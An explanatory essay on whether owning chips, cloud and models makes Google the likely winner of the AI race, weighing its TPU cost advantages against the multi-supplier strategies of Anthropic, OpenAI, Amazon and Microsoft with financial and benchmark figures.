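# Does owning chips, cloud and models make Google the likely winner of the AI race?

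## The case that owning the full stack will win the race for Google

Google is a frontier lab, one of the few companies developing the most capable AI models. Its closest competitors are OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic, which makes Claude. Google owns more of the technology behind its AI than either of them. It designs its own AI chips, runs them in its own data centres, rents capacity to other companies through Google Cloud, and puts its Gemini models into products that billions of people use. OpenAI and Anthropic buy or rent most of their computing power, and Anthropic gets a good deal of it from Google. Google's leaders say that owning these parts gives the company lower costs and larger scale than OpenAI or Anthropic can reach. Many investors have agreed since late 2025, but Nvidia, rival cloud providers and both labs dispute it.

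### The layers and who owns them

The AI stack is the set of layers needed to deliver AI: chips at the bottom, then data centres and the cloud services that rent them out, then models, then products. A company that owns several successive layers is vertically integrated, or "full stack" in Google's phrase.

AI chips are used for training and inference. Training makes a model by running enormous amounts of text and other data through it and adjusting its internal numbers. Inference runs the finished model to answer users. Most of the world's AI does both on graphics processing units (GPUs), fairly general chips whose market Nvidia dominates. Google's tensor processing unit (TPU) is a custom chip built around large grids of multiply-and-add circuits, because neural networks consist mostly of that arithmetic. *TPUv7* (Patel, Xie and Nishball, 2025), a report from the chip research firm SemiAnalysis,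 traces the TPU to 2013, when Google worked out that offering AI on any significant scale would mean doubling its number of data centres. TPUs entered production in 2016. Cloud customers could rent them from 2018, but for years Google used them mainly for its own work.

| Company | Chips | Data centres and cloud | Models | Products |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | TPUs; also buys GPUs | Google Cloud | Gemini | Search, YouTube, Android, Workspace |
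| Microsoft | Maia; relies mostly on GPUs | Azure | MAI; leans on OpenAI | Windows, Office, Copilot |
| Amazon | Trainium; also buys GPUs | Amazon Web Services | Nova; leans on Anthropic | Online store, Alexa |
| Nvidia | GPUs | Stakes in smaller clouds such as CoreWeave | Nemotron | Mostly tools for developers |
| OpenAI | Announced a design with Broadcom in 2025; relies mostly on GPUs | Mostly rents | GPT | ChatGPT, Codex |
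| Anthropic | Uses TPUs, Trainium and GPUs | Mostly rents | Claude | Claude apps, Claude Code |

Amazon and Microsoft also have their own chips, cloud and models, so Google's claim to be the only full-stack company depends on quality. Thomas Kurian, who runs Google Cloud, conceded this in an April 2026 interview with the Financial Times, *Google banks on AI edge to catch up to cloud rivals*, when he said he did not think the other cloud companies were building models "of any quality at least".

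Google also depends on other companies for parts of its stack. It owns no chip factories, so the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes its TPUs, and outside suppliers provide the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Google also shares the design work. In a December 2025 podcast interview transcribed by the site Versolexis, the technology investor Gavin Baker says that Broadcom, an American chip company, turns Google's overall design into something a factory can build, and manages TSMC. Baker puts Broadcom's gross margin on this work (the share of the price left after the direct cost of production) at 50 to 55%. Google has brought in a second, cheaper partner, Taiwan's MediaTek, which Baker reads as a warning to Broadcom about price. Google also remains a large customer of Nvidia. The Financial Times cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that Google controls about 3.8 million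 TPUs and 1.3 million GPUs, together about a quarter of the world's AI computing power.

### What "winning" means

People who call Google the likely winner may mean it will have the best model, the most users, the most profit or the highest market value. A company can lead on one of these and trail on another.

Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said in October 2026 that the Gemini app had reached 1 billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). That figure excludes people who use Gemini only through Search. Profit is a less clear measure of success in AI than user numbers. In Alphabet's *2026 Q1 Earnings Call* (2026), Google Services, the division that includes Search and YouTube, reported operating income of $40.6 billion for the quarter, compared with $6.6 billion for Google Cloud. With that much advertising income, Alphabet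 could earn more than any AI lab for years without winning the AI race. Market value depends on forecasts of future profits and can change within hours.

Google could also profit from the AI race without having the best model, because it is Anthropic's supplier and part-owner as well as its competitor. In April 2026 it agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic and to provide five gigawatts of computing capacity over five years, which the Financial Times valued at more than $200 billion. That same month, in *An Interview with Google Cloud CEO Thomas Kurian About the Agentic Moment*, Ben Thompson of the strategy newsletter Stratechery asked Kurian whether it was still a win if Anthropic took business from Gemini. Kurian answered that Google earns money from many parts of the stack and does not see the contest as zero-sum. That is a good answer if winning means profit, but it doesn't address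 whether Google will have the best model.

### The argument as Google makes it

Pichai has made this case on earnings calls for years. In October 2024 he told investors that Google was "uniquely positioned to lead in the era of AI" because of its full-stack approach, which he said combined infrastructure (data centres, chips and a fibre network), research teams that build the models, and products that reach billions of people (Pichai, 2024). He said that all seven Google products with more than 2 billion monthly users already used Gemini models, and that this reach created "a virtuous cycle". By "lead" he seems to have meant having both the best research and the most users.

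A year later, the emphasis had moved toward selling the infrastructure. Pichai (2025) called it "a key differentiator", said that no other company offered a wide range of both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, and pointed to Anthropic's plan to use up to 1 million TPUs. On the next call, *Q4 earnings call*, he described a "vertically optimized AI" that ran from chips to the agents businesses use. He made the case most plainly on Alphabet's April 2026 call. When an analyst asked how Google compared with its competitors, he said that owning both the models and the silicon "really helps us stay ahead of the curve". In *Q2 2026 earnings call* that July, Pichai (2026) listed chips, models, data, security and agent platforms, "all designed to work together".

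Kurian has a cloud business to sell, and by winning he mostly means profit and market share. In December 2025 he told Fortune (2025) that a complete stack explained why Google Cloud was growing faster than the other large clouds. He told Stratechery, "We're the only ones with chips, models", and also listed the company data that feeds the models, security tools and an agent platform. By October 2026 he was reporting more than 100 significant TPU customers (Haranas, 2026, *Google Cloud Sales Explode 103 Percent As CEO Touts TPU ‘Extraordinary Demand’*). Google Cloud has doubled its market share since he arrived, from 7 to 14%, but in April 2026 it was still a distant third behind Amazon and Microsoft.

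### How ownership could become an advantage

Most simply, Google saves money by not paying Nvidia's margin. A part that costs $10,000 to make sells for between $20,000 and $22,000 at Broadcom's gross margin of 50 to 55%, and for $40,000 at about 75%, which is roughly what Nvidia earns across its business. Patel and colleagues add that Nvidia takes its margin on the whole system, including the networking, ordinary processors and cabling, while Broadcom takes its margin on less of the system. Kurian told the Financial Times that Google is "not shipping 80 per cent" of each dollar of revenue to a chip or model supplier, and so has more left to invest.

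The arithmetic overstates the final gap, because electricity and buildings cost about the same whichever chip is used and Google has to pay its own chip designers. Even so, Patel and colleagues estimate that Google's full hourly cost for its 2025 chip, Ironwood, is about 44% below that of a comparable Nvidia server. Baker says a company with such a lead could sell AI at a loss, for instance at a margin of minus 30%, and make it hard for competitors who depend on outside money to raise any. This is the most direct way a cheaper chip could win Google the race, but it works only while the chip stays cheaper.

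Google also designs chips and models together. Kurian argues that a company needs its own large AI lab to build a really good AI chip, because the lab knows what the next models will need. The history of the TPU gives him some support. According to Patel and colleagues, Google's main AI workload until 2023 was the recommendation systems behind Search and advertising, which do relatively little calculation for each piece of data they move, so early TPUs had modest peak speeds. Language models need far more calculation. For Trillium, the sixth generation, Google enlarged each grid of circuits from 128 by 128 to 256 by 256, which doubled peak speed on a similar area of silicon with the same manufacturing process. In April 2026 it split the eighth generation into two chips, the 8t for training and the 8i for inference.

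Pichai cites falling costs as evidence of the benefits. The machine cost of an AI Overview, the AI-written summary above search results, fell by more than 90% in the eighteen months to October 2024, while the model behind it doubled in size. The unit cost of serving Gemini fell by 78% over 2025. But both figures compare Google with its own past, and costs were falling at every lab in those years. Pichai credited the 78% to "model optimizations, efficiency and utilization improvements", most of which a lab could also pursue on rented chips.

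A third argument is that Google has more control over its hardware supply. Patel and colleagues think this gives it an advantage over cloud companies that run on GPUs, which have to compete for whatever Nvidia can deliver. Even so, Google has not had enough chips. In late 2025 Patel and colleagues named electricity as its main bottleneck and partly blamed slow contracting, since Google could take up to three years to get from first talks with a new data-centre supplier to a signed contract. Google avoided this delay by guaranteeing the rent of Fluidstack, a smaller cloud company that could move faster, and in March 2026 Alphabet completed its purchase of Intersect, which builds data centres and energy projects. Supply was still short in July, when Pichai told investors "we continue to be supply constrained".

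Kurian's favourite argument is that Google gains from running Search, YouTube, Gemini and outside customers' work on a single fleet of machines. People ask chatbots questions when they are awake, so a company that made TPUs only for itself would leave some of them idle at night. Google can sell those hours at spot prices. Outside customers also increase the number of chips Google orders, which gets it better terms from suppliers. Pichai likewise says that TPU sales bring economies of scale that help pay for the next generation. The volume argument is probably the stronger of the two, because Google's own training runs could fill most of the night when computing is scarce.

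Google also has to ration its shared fleet. In April, Pichai said he divides it by starting with what Google DeepMind, the company's AI lab, needs to train frontier models, and then planning for Search, YouTube and Cloud. He also said Cloud's revenue would have been higher if Google could have met demand. OpenAI doesn't have to supply an advertising or cloud business of that size.

Alphabet can also fund its investment from the cash its business generates. In the first quarter of 2026, Google Services earned $40.6 billion of operating income, a 45% margin, and Alphabet's operations as a whole brought in $45.8 billion of cash. Capital expenditure, mostly on data centres and the equipment in them, took $35.7 billion, which left $10.1 billion of free cash flow. OpenAI and Anthropic were meanwhile losing tens of billions of dollars a year, according to the Financial Times, and had raised more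 than $150 billion in 2026 to cover the losses. Kurian predicted a shakeout within two years because private investors were "reaching a saturation point".

This may be the strongest part of the case, since it holds even if TPUs are no cheaper than GPUs. But Alphabet planned capital expenditure of $180 to $190 billion for 2026, more than the $174.4 billion its operations had generated over the previous twelve months, and expected to spend significantly more in 2027. Advertising income lets Google wait longer for returns on its AI investment, but at that rate of spending, cash flow has to keep growing or Alphabet has to draw on its savings and borrow.

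### How opinion turned

Google had most of these assets when OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, but for the next two years few investors gave it credit for them. Its hurried reply, a chatbot named Bard, made a factual error about the James Webb Space Telescope in its launch advertisement. When journalists noticed, on 8 February 2023, Alphabet's shares fell almost 8%, erasing about $100 billion of market value in a day. "A lot of people told us we were dead in 2023", Kurian later told Stratechery. In the middle of 2025 investors were still selling the stock because they feared that chatbots would replace the search engine.

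Google released Gemini 3 in November 2025, having trained it, like every earlier Gemini, entirely on TPUs. Patel and colleagues ranked it and Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Opus as the two best models in the world, and took Gemini 3 as proof that TPUs could handle the hardest job in AI computing, the initial training of a frontier model. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, warned his staff of "rough vibes" ahead. But the ranking is better evidence for TPUs than for owning the full stack, because Anthropic trained its model on several kinds of hardware, including TPUs, and owned none of the designs.

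Alphabet's shares rose about 65% in 2025, according to Reuters' *Alphabet hits $4 trillion valuation, surpasses Apple* (2026). On 7 January 2026 the company closed at $3.89 trillion and passed Apple for the first time since 2019, according to Advisor Perspectives' *Alphabet Overtakes Apple, Becoming Second to Nvidia in Size* (2026). It reached $4 trillion five days later, on the day Apple confirmed that Gemini would run Siri. After first-quarter results in April the shares jumped 10% and Alphabet's value passed $4.6 trillion, and The Next Web (2026) reported that options traders saw a 53% chance of it overtaking Nvidia by mid-May. On 8 May Alphabet stood at $4.8 trillion and Nvidia at $5.2 trillion. Vlastelica (2026), in *AI wins have Alphabet poised to become world’s biggest company*, calculates that Alphabet's shares had risen 160% in a year and 43% since the end of October, compared with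 6.3% for Nvidia's since October. Alphabet's shares now cost 28 times expected earnings, compared with a ten-year average below 21. But in October 2026 they lost nearly 12% in a day despite record cloud growth.

Alphabet's shares also rose for reasons other than its chips and models. In September 2025 a judge in the US government's antitrust case against Google declined to make the company sell its Chrome browser, and the shares jumped. Axios' *Alphabet is Wall Street's AI darling* (2026) attributes the rise partly to investors' growing worry about AI spending, because Alphabet was then spending a smaller share of its revenue on AI than the other big cloud companies.

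The investors who named Google as the winner did not all share its reasoning either. Luke O'Neill of CooksonPeirce Wealth Management, which owned both Alphabet and Nvidia, told Vlastelica that Alphabet was in a prime position to be "the biggest winner of AI". He meant in market value, and his reason was that if one of Alphabet's businesses falters, the others can make up for it. Divyaunsh Divatia of Janus Henderson was thinking of profit, and liked that Alphabet's came from many sources, while Nvidia "is just a chipmaker". Neither argument depends on TPUs making Gemini cheaper or better. The analyst Sarbjeet Johal came closer to Google's own case. He told theCUBE (2026), a technology video outlet, that Google had better economics than most other clouds because it avoided paying GPU suppliers' margins.

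Baker disagreed at the height of the excitement over Gemini 3. He accepted that Google was the cheapest producer of AI output, but called its advantage "temporary" and attributed it largely to timing. Nvidia's Blackwell chips had arrived late because they were hard to install. A rack of them weighed about 3,000 pounds, three times as much as its predecessor, drew 130 kilowatts instead of 30, and needed liquid cooling. Google had therefore trained Gemini 3 on new TPUs while its rivals were still using an older generation of GPUs. Baker expected the first models trained on Blackwell in early 2026, and expected companies that owned the improved version, the GB300, to become the cheapest producers after that. He thought Google's conservative chip designs and its split between Broadcom and MediaTek would slow the TPU down just as Nvidia moved to a new GPU every year. Selling AI at a loss would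 then become painful for Google, he argued, and might start to hurt its share price.

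## The case that rivals can win without owning every layer

Baker's objection was about timing, but other sceptics doubt that a company needs its own chips, cloud and models to win. Anthropic, OpenAI, Amazon and Microsoft all buy some of what Google makes for itself from other companies, and each has a reason to think this will work.

### What the theory predicts

Strategy writers usually treat this as a choice between integration and modularity. An integrated company designs the main parts of its product together, while a modular one assembles parts that meet a common standard, as PC makers did with Intel's processors and Microsoft's Windows. The business scholar Clayton Christensen argued in *The Innovator's Solution* that the better choice depends on how good the product already is. While it falls short of what customers need, companies compete on performance, and integrated ones can get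 more out of the technology because common standards restrict what engineers can try. In his example, nobody could run an independent factory for early mainframe computers or sell memory for them separately, because the design of each part depended on the others. He thought modular rivals overtake the integrated company once the product does more than most customers need.

Ben Thompson applied this to AI in 2024, in Stratechery's *AI Integration and Modularization*. He agreed with Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, that Google was following Apple's integrated approach, and he thought it was already helping Google. Gemini 1.5 could take in 2 million tokens (word fragments) at once, which he thought almost certainly required Google's infrastructure and model teams to work together. But he doubted the advantage would last. Apple had stayed ahead because consumers pay extra for a device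 that feels well made, whereas Google mostly offers internet services, which both it and Meta had built on commodity hardware.

Thompson allowed for one exception. Google's approach would gain if much better models were still to come and could disrupt all of computing, because reaching them would take every possible optimisation. He didn't expect this, and predicted that models would become similar enough for developers to treat them as commodities. By late 2026 the exception looks more likely than it did. Anthropic told investors in a November filing that it might "imminently" meet its own definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", according to *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026). If models are still improving that fast, Google has the advantage under Christensen's theory.

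Christensen's theory favours owning two layers only when they are hard to design separately, and some layers of AI separate fairly easily. TSMC makes both TPUs and Nvidia's GPUs, so it is the kind of independent manufacturer that Christensen said could not have existed in the early mainframe industry. Claude 4.5 Opus kept up with Gemini 3 even though it relied on chips designed by other companies. Christensen also applied his rule to each tier of a market separately. A model that is good enough to answer customers' emails may be nowhere near good enough to do scientific research, so modular companies could win the first market while an integrated one wins the second.

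After the release of Gemini 3, Thompson argued in Stratechery's *Google, Nvidia, and OpenAI* that the more customers a rival has to win over separately, the safer a company is. Nvidia sells mainly to a few giant buyers, and the head of any one of them can order engineers to work around CUDA, Nvidia's programming platform. More than 800 million people were using ChatGPT every week, and Google would have to change their habits one person at a time. He therefore liked OpenAI's chances better than Nvidia's, even though OpenAI was losing more money than ever. He worried that ChatGPT carried no advertising, which left Google free to outspend it for years. His argument about habit has since weakened, because the Gemini app has reached 1 billion users without ChatGPT collapsing.

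### Anthropic spreads its work over several chips

Anthropic trains and runs Claude on Google's TPUs, Nvidia's GPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips. It says this lets it "match workloads to the chips best suited for them" (CRN, *Broadcom Signs Anthropic, Google TPU ‘Groundbreaking’ Deals To Drive AI Capacity*). Anthropic has written its own software to assign the work, which it told investors took years of investment (Forlini, 2026, *Anthropic plans to spend up to $567 billion on compute*).

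The best argument for this strategy is that Anthropic doesn't have to predict which chip will win. If Nvidia pulls ahead, as Baker expected, Anthropic can place its next order with Nvidia, while Google has committed a decade of work to the TPU. Google also buys GPUs, so the difference is one of degree. Several suppliers also compete for Anthropic's business, and three of them, Google, Amazon and Microsoft, have invested in it.

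Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October before its public share sale, showed how much the company had promised these suppliers. The technology commentator Parekh (2026), in *AI*, picks out $161.2 billion of leases on TPU systems through Broadcom, $114.5 billion with Google Cloud, and a possible further $125 to $150 billion of TPU computing. A week after the filing, Anthropic raised the Google Cloud figure to $121.3 billion, which the table uses along with contract terms from Sean (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds*, and Forlini's figure for SpaceX.

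| Supplier | Amount | Period | What Anthropic gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broadcom | $161.2 billion | Five-year leases | TPU systems |
| Google Cloud | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | Cloud capacity; TPU share undisclosed |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5 billion | To 2029 | Nvidia GPUs |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | Cloud capacity, including Trainium |
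| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | Cloud capacity |
| Google and others | $125 to $150 billion (estimate) | 2028 to 2031 | More TPU computing |

Anthropic gave no total for its compute commitments in October, and early counts ranged from $542 billion (Forlini) to roughly $800 billion in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026). The company then put the total at $895.4 billion on 2 November and, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026), at $900.9 billion on 10 November.

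Parekh concludes that TPUs account for about half of the total, but their share of what Anthropic has firmly promised is lower. His sum includes spending planned for 2028 to 2031, which Sean says Anthropic left out of its table of obligations. The Broadcom leases and the Google Cloud minimum come to $282.5 billion, which is a little under a third of the November total and more than twice the SpaceX figure, though some of the Google Cloud money may go on other chips.

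These contracts limit Anthropic's bargaining power. It must pay the three cloud companies their minimums whether or not it uses the capacity, so it can make suppliers compete only for new orders. It has many new orders to place, since its computing bill rose about 77% in a single quarter, to $9.9 billion. But it pays more when it needs chips quickly. In the third quarter it used $5.0 billion of short-term capacity, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under its long contracts. Rijo reports that this spending and $2.0 billion of non-cash charges for matching staff donations turned an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter into a loss of $567 million in the third.

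Anthropic also depends on companies that compete with it. It warned investors that its cloud suppliers might "prioritize their own compute needs" and might learn things about its business that they could use against it. So far Google seems to have put outside customers first. They have bought so many TPU hours that Google's researchers have had to queue for theirs, according to *OpenAI reportedly plans to buy Google’s TPU chips alongside Nvidia* (Constantin, 2026).

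The suppliers are also lenders. Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42 billion to lease the chips it supplies, and Anthropic acknowledged that this creates potential conflicts of interest (Dina, 2026, *Broadcom will lend Anthropic up to $42bn to lease its AI chips*). The notes carry 9% interest, which Anthropic adds to the debt instead of paying in cash (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*). At that rate, a debt grows by about half in five years. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding to revenue targets.

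This expensive borrowing weakens the argument that only a company with Alphabet's cash can afford to compete. Epoch AI traced nearly $50 billion of debt behind Anthropic's American data-centre programme, much of it arranged in early 2026, before the company's revenue surged. About $35 billion of that pays for TPU systems, and Broadcom has conditionally agreed to support much of the financing if Anthropic stops paying. Kurian had predicted that private investors would run out of patience with the labs, but Anthropic has since turned to public investors. It priced its shares at $83 on 18 November, and the company itself sold 956 million of them, raising about $79 billion before fees (Anthropic, 2026). It already held $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of September. Together, these sums are about three times its $70.7 billion of commitments for the next year.

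The trouble comes later, because Anthropic expects to incur $451.6 billion of these compute commitments by the end of 2030, or about $106 billion a year. Its third-quarter revenue of $17.0 billion amounts to about $68 billion a year. Revenue grew 47% in that quarter, so one more quarter like it would nearly close the gap. But customers can leave at any time, as Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*, while Anthropic can't get out of its commitments. Serving customers took less than a third of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, according to Downing (2026) in *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, but cutting research wouldn't save much because Anthropic would still owe most of the money.

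Anthropic wants more control over its infrastructure but still leaves the ownership to others. Under a programme called Anthropic Direct, it leases chips and buildings from partners instead of renting finished capacity from a cloud company, and it expects "long-term economic advantages" from this. It spent $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, and by the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that had yet to start, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). Alphabet's capital expenditure was $35.7 billion in the first quarter alone.

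### OpenAI contracts for scale

OpenAI has prioritised getting a lot of computing power quickly over getting it cheaply. In January 2025 it announced Stargate, a data-centre programme with partners including SoftBank and Oracle, with a target of $500 billion over four years. According to Parekh, Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in August 2026 that OpenAI had committed to spending roughly $600 billion on Nvidia servers through 2030. Spread evenly from August, that would be about $136 billion a year, compared with the $195 to $205 billion Alphabet now plans for all its capital expenditure in 2026.

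The success of Google's own Gemini 3 gave this strategy some support. Thompson attributed that success largely to the model's size and the computing behind it, and concluded that more computing was the most important factor in catching up. On that view, a lab with enough GPUs can match Google even if it pays more for each chip. It might even do better than a lab that waits for cheaper chips, as long as someone keeps funding it.

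Much of OpenAI's supply is still only planned. Today it relies mostly on Nvidia's GPUs, which it uses through cloud companies. The first Stargate site, in Abilene, Texas, has been running since 2025. Nvidia has agreed to provide more than $100 billion of credit support for another data-centre project, in Ohio, which will use only Nvidia chips. In June 2026, OpenAI unveiled its own chip, made with Broadcom, and said it would start using it by the end of the year. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Plans to Buy Google's Chips as Part of Its AI Build-Out* (2026) reports that the chip is called Jalapeno and that Richard Ho, who heads the team behind it, used to work on Google's TPUs. Parekh also counts AMD, Amazon and the chip start-up Cerebras among OpenAI's suppliers, but none of them has a commitment on the scale of Nvidia's.

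OpenAI's plan to buy TPUs is the least certain. The Information reported it in October 2026 in *OpenAI, a Longtime Nvidia Customer, Plans to Buy Google’s AI Chips*, citing one unnamed person. Bloomberg, also citing an unnamed person, added that the terms were not final. OpenAI has backed away from TPUs before. Reuters reported in June 2025 that it had begun renting them, and soon afterwards OpenAI said it had no active plans to use them in its products. Companies can also use talk of buying TPUs to get a discount from Nvidia. This time, however, OpenAI has advertised for an engineer to lead the work of adapting its frontier models to TPUs for training and inference. Oracle, one of its main cloud suppliers, will offer Google's newest TPUs from 2027.

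OpenAI's main weakness is its dependence on Nvidia, which is its largest chip supplier, has invested tens of billions of dollars in it and backs some of its borrowing. OpenAI has promised to keep buying GPUs until 2030, even if they turn out to be poor value. Jalapeno and the TPU talks look like an attempt to reduce that risk. They also bring OpenAI closer to both of its rivals, since Google designs chips for its own models and Anthropic uses a mix of suppliers.

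### Amazon has a second stack and other companies' models

Amazon comes closest to copying Google, but its customers mostly want other labs' models rather than its own, Nova. Customers get those models through Amazon's Bedrock service, and chief executive Andy Jassy says that "most of Bedrock today is being run on top of Trainium", Amazon's own chip. Sirois (2026), in *Alphabet and Amazon Custom Silicon*, reports that Amazon's chips saved customers more than $2 billion in the third quarter of 2026.

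Jassy expects six to eight models to reach about the same quality. If he is right, Amazon can make money on whichever one customers choose without having to train the best one itself. That contradicts Kurian's claim that a really good AI chip needs a large AI lab in the same company. Thompson made a similar argument in 2024, when he doubted that cloud companies' own chips would become a major threat to Nvidia without full integration. Trainium's progress is evidence against that view, although Amazon has had close access to a frontier lab, Anthropic. In October 2025 Amazon opened Project Rainier, a cluster of nearly 500,000 Trainium2 chips, for Anthropic's use. In April 2026 Anthropic agreed to spend more than $100 billion with Amazon over ten years for up to five gigawatts of Trainium capacity, according to InterCapital. At the same time, Amazon promised to invest up to $25 billion more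 in Anthropic.

Amazon gets many of the benefits of owning a lab by having Anthropic as a customer, but it can't control Anthropic. Their agreement caps Amazon's stake at 12%, and Anthropic has promised slightly more money to Google Cloud than to Amazon. Losing Anthropic would also be a serious loss, because its $110 billion minimum commitment makes up about 19% of all the business Amazon Web Services has under contract.

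Amazon's cloud results show that the model-neutral approach can grow, but Google's cloud grew faster. In the third quarter of 2026, Amazon's cloud revenue rose 39% to $46.0 billion, and Google's rose 103% to $30.7 billion. Google also added more revenue in dollars, about $15.6 billion to Amazon's $12.9 billion, although its total now includes sales of TPU hardware. Amazon's cloud still earned more operating income, $17.8 billion to Google's $11.1 billion. Amazon plans to sell Trainium outside its own cloud from late 2027, which would copy another part of Google's strategy.

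### Microsoft expects models to become commodities

Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, makes the most direct argument against Google's approach. In a November 2025 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, he warned that a company that builds the best model may suffer a "winner's curse", because it does the hard and expensive work and then a rival copies the result and turns it into a commodity. The profit would go to whoever has the customers' data and the software they use every day, which Microsoft has in Office and Windows.

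Nadella hasn't always talked this way. In October 2023 he told investors that Microsoft had "a full stack approach", with one OpenAI model behind all its products and improvements reaching down to the chips. A month later OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman and the lab nearly collapsed. Thompson thinks this taught Microsoft how risky it is to build around a partner it doesn't control, and suspects that it would still integrate more if it could. Nadella may therefore be making the commodity argument partly because Microsoft can't integrate as much as it would like.

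Microsoft's spending suggests that it is also unsure it can win without owning every layer. It introduced the Maia 200, a chip for inference, in January 2026, and it trains its own MAI models. But it still relies on OpenAI, whose models are now also available from Amazon and Google. Its contract with Anthropic, which started in November 2026, gives it another lab as a customer but no control over the models. Relying on suppliers has also caused delays. According to Sean, Microsoft told investors in October that some GPU capacity it rents from other companies was arriving late. Anthropic can cancel any part of its order that Microsoft fails to deliver.

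Customers did not yet treat models as commodities in 2026. Mowshowitz writes that Anthropic struggled in the third quarter compared with OpenAI and others, partly because users disliked several of its new models and were impressed by OpenAI's Astra. Those preferences would hardly have mattered if customers thought the models were interchangeable. But the episode also suggests that customers switch quickly, so a lab with the best model may keep its advantage only until the next release.

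If Nadella is right, Google could still gain. When products are interchangeable, the cheapest producer usually does best, and Google says its chips make production cheap. That would help it against Microsoft, which relies mostly on GPUs, but much less against Anthropic, which already runs Claude on Google's TPUs.

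## Whether Google's chips are cheaper than Nvidia's, and for whom

Cheaper computing would help Google whether or not models become commodities, so it matters a lot how much its TPUs save. The best public evidence comes from SemiAnalysis, which in November 2025 modelled the cost of training and in September 2026 tested how well the chips run models for users. TPUs were cheaper than Nvidia's GPUs in most like-for-like comparisons, but Anthropic also gets much of that saving, and Nvidia still leads in some of the ways labs run their models.

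### Cost per useful calculation

A chip's peak speed is the number of calculations, or FLOPs, it could do each second if nothing slowed it down. Training runs fall well short of this because chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or from each other. The share of peak speed that a run achieves is called its model FLOP utilization (MFU). Patel and colleagues use 30% as a rule of thumb for training on Nvidia's GPUs.

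Part of the shortfall comes from the way Nvidia advertises its chips. It calculates peak speed from the highest clock speed a chip can reach, even if the chip hits its power limit and slows down moments later. In tests designed to push them as hard as possible, Nvidia's Hopper chips reached about 80% of the advertised peak, and the newer Blackwell chips reached between 70% and 80%. Google has mostly used TPUs itself, so it has had less reason to inflate the numbers.

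A buyer should therefore compare the cost of each useful calculation. This is a chip's total cost of ownership (TCO) per hour, which covers purchase, power, housing and networking, divided by the useful work it does in that hour. Patel and colleagues estimated that Ironwood's TCO per hour is 44% lower for Google than that of the GB200, a Blackwell chip. Ironwood's peak speed is also about 10% lower, so at the same MFU, Google would pay about 38% less for each calculation (1 − 0.56/0.90).

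### The training estimate

Patel and colleagues also compared Ironwood with the GB300, which Baker expected to overtake it. If the GB300 runs at 30% MFU (the share of a chip's peak computing speed that goes to useful calculations), a TPU running at 15% would cost Google the same per useful calculation. Anthropic, which rents TPUs from Google Cloud at an estimated $1.60 an hour, would break even at 19%. If the TPU reached 40%, Google would save 62% (1 − 15/40) and Anthropic 52% (1 − 19/40).

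The 40% is a generous assumption. Patel and colleagues didn't measure it. They think Google and Anthropic could reach it because both have excellent compiler engineers (who turn a model's code into efficient instructions for the chip), and they leave the GB300 at 30%. Their break-even points also give the savings under less favourable assumptions:

| MFU on the TPU | MFU on the GB300 | Google saves | Anthropic saves |
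|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 30% | 62% | 52% |
| 30% | 30% | 50% | 37% |
| 30% | 40% | 33% | 16% |

The TPU is cheaper in every row, but Anthropic's saving drops from about half to a sixth if the GB300 runs more efficiently. The model is good evidence that TPUs make training cheaper, but weak evidence of how much cheaper.

### The serving test

In *TPU Inference Externalization Full Steam Ahead*, Ibarra, Quilici and Shan (2026) published the first third-party results for Ironwood on InferenceX, SemiAnalysis's public inference benchmark. They ran Qwen3.5 397B, a large model that anyone can download, on Ironwood and on two Blackwell chips, the B200 and B300. Each request contained about 8,000 tokens and each answer about 1,000. All the chips used FP8, a format that stores each number in eight bits. They then divided each chip's estimated hourly cost by the number of tokens it processed. For Ironwood,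 they used the price an outside lab would pay.

A chip can serve more people at once if each gets a slower answer, so comparing chips' costs only makes sense at equal speed. The table gives the cost per million tokens, counting both requests and answers.

| Speed of service | Ironwood | B200 | B300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens per second for each user | $0.181 | $0.222 | $0.276 |
| Typical answer complete in 20 seconds | $0.098 | $0.106 | $0.132 |

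At 100 tokens per second, Ironwood was about 19% cheaper than the B200 and 34% cheaper than the B300. The B200 is the fairer comparison, since the B300 costs more per hour and, at least at low speeds, processed almost exactly as many tokens. Ironwood did best at 20 tokens per second, where it delivered 50.4% more tokens per dollar than the B200. But at that speed users waited 5.4 seconds for an answer to begin, compared with 3.75 on the B200. For answers that took about 30 seconds, the B200 was cheaper.

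This lead comes almost entirely from Ironwood's lower price. Even at 20 tokens per second, Ironwood processed only 5% more than the B200, and over most of the range it was slower. The published ratios imply that Ironwood costs an outside buyer about $1.21 an hour and a B200 about $1.73. Nvidia could therefore remove much of the advantage by cutting its prices, which its high margins would allow.

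Google also had some influence on the test results. It chose Qwen3.5 as the first model to support, and its engineers did much of the tuning of the TPU software, which was still in private testing. Other models may do worse. Ironwood multiplies numbers in grids 256 wide, so a model like OpenAI's downloadable gpt-oss, whose attention layers (the parts that relate words to each other) work in blocks of 64, can use at most a quarter of the grid for that step. In Sequoia Capital's *Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis*, Patel argues that TPUs struggle to run DeepSeek's model because the Chinese lab designed parts of it around Nvidia's Hopper chips. Google can design Gemini to suit the TPU, but a customer running someone else's model has no control over its design.

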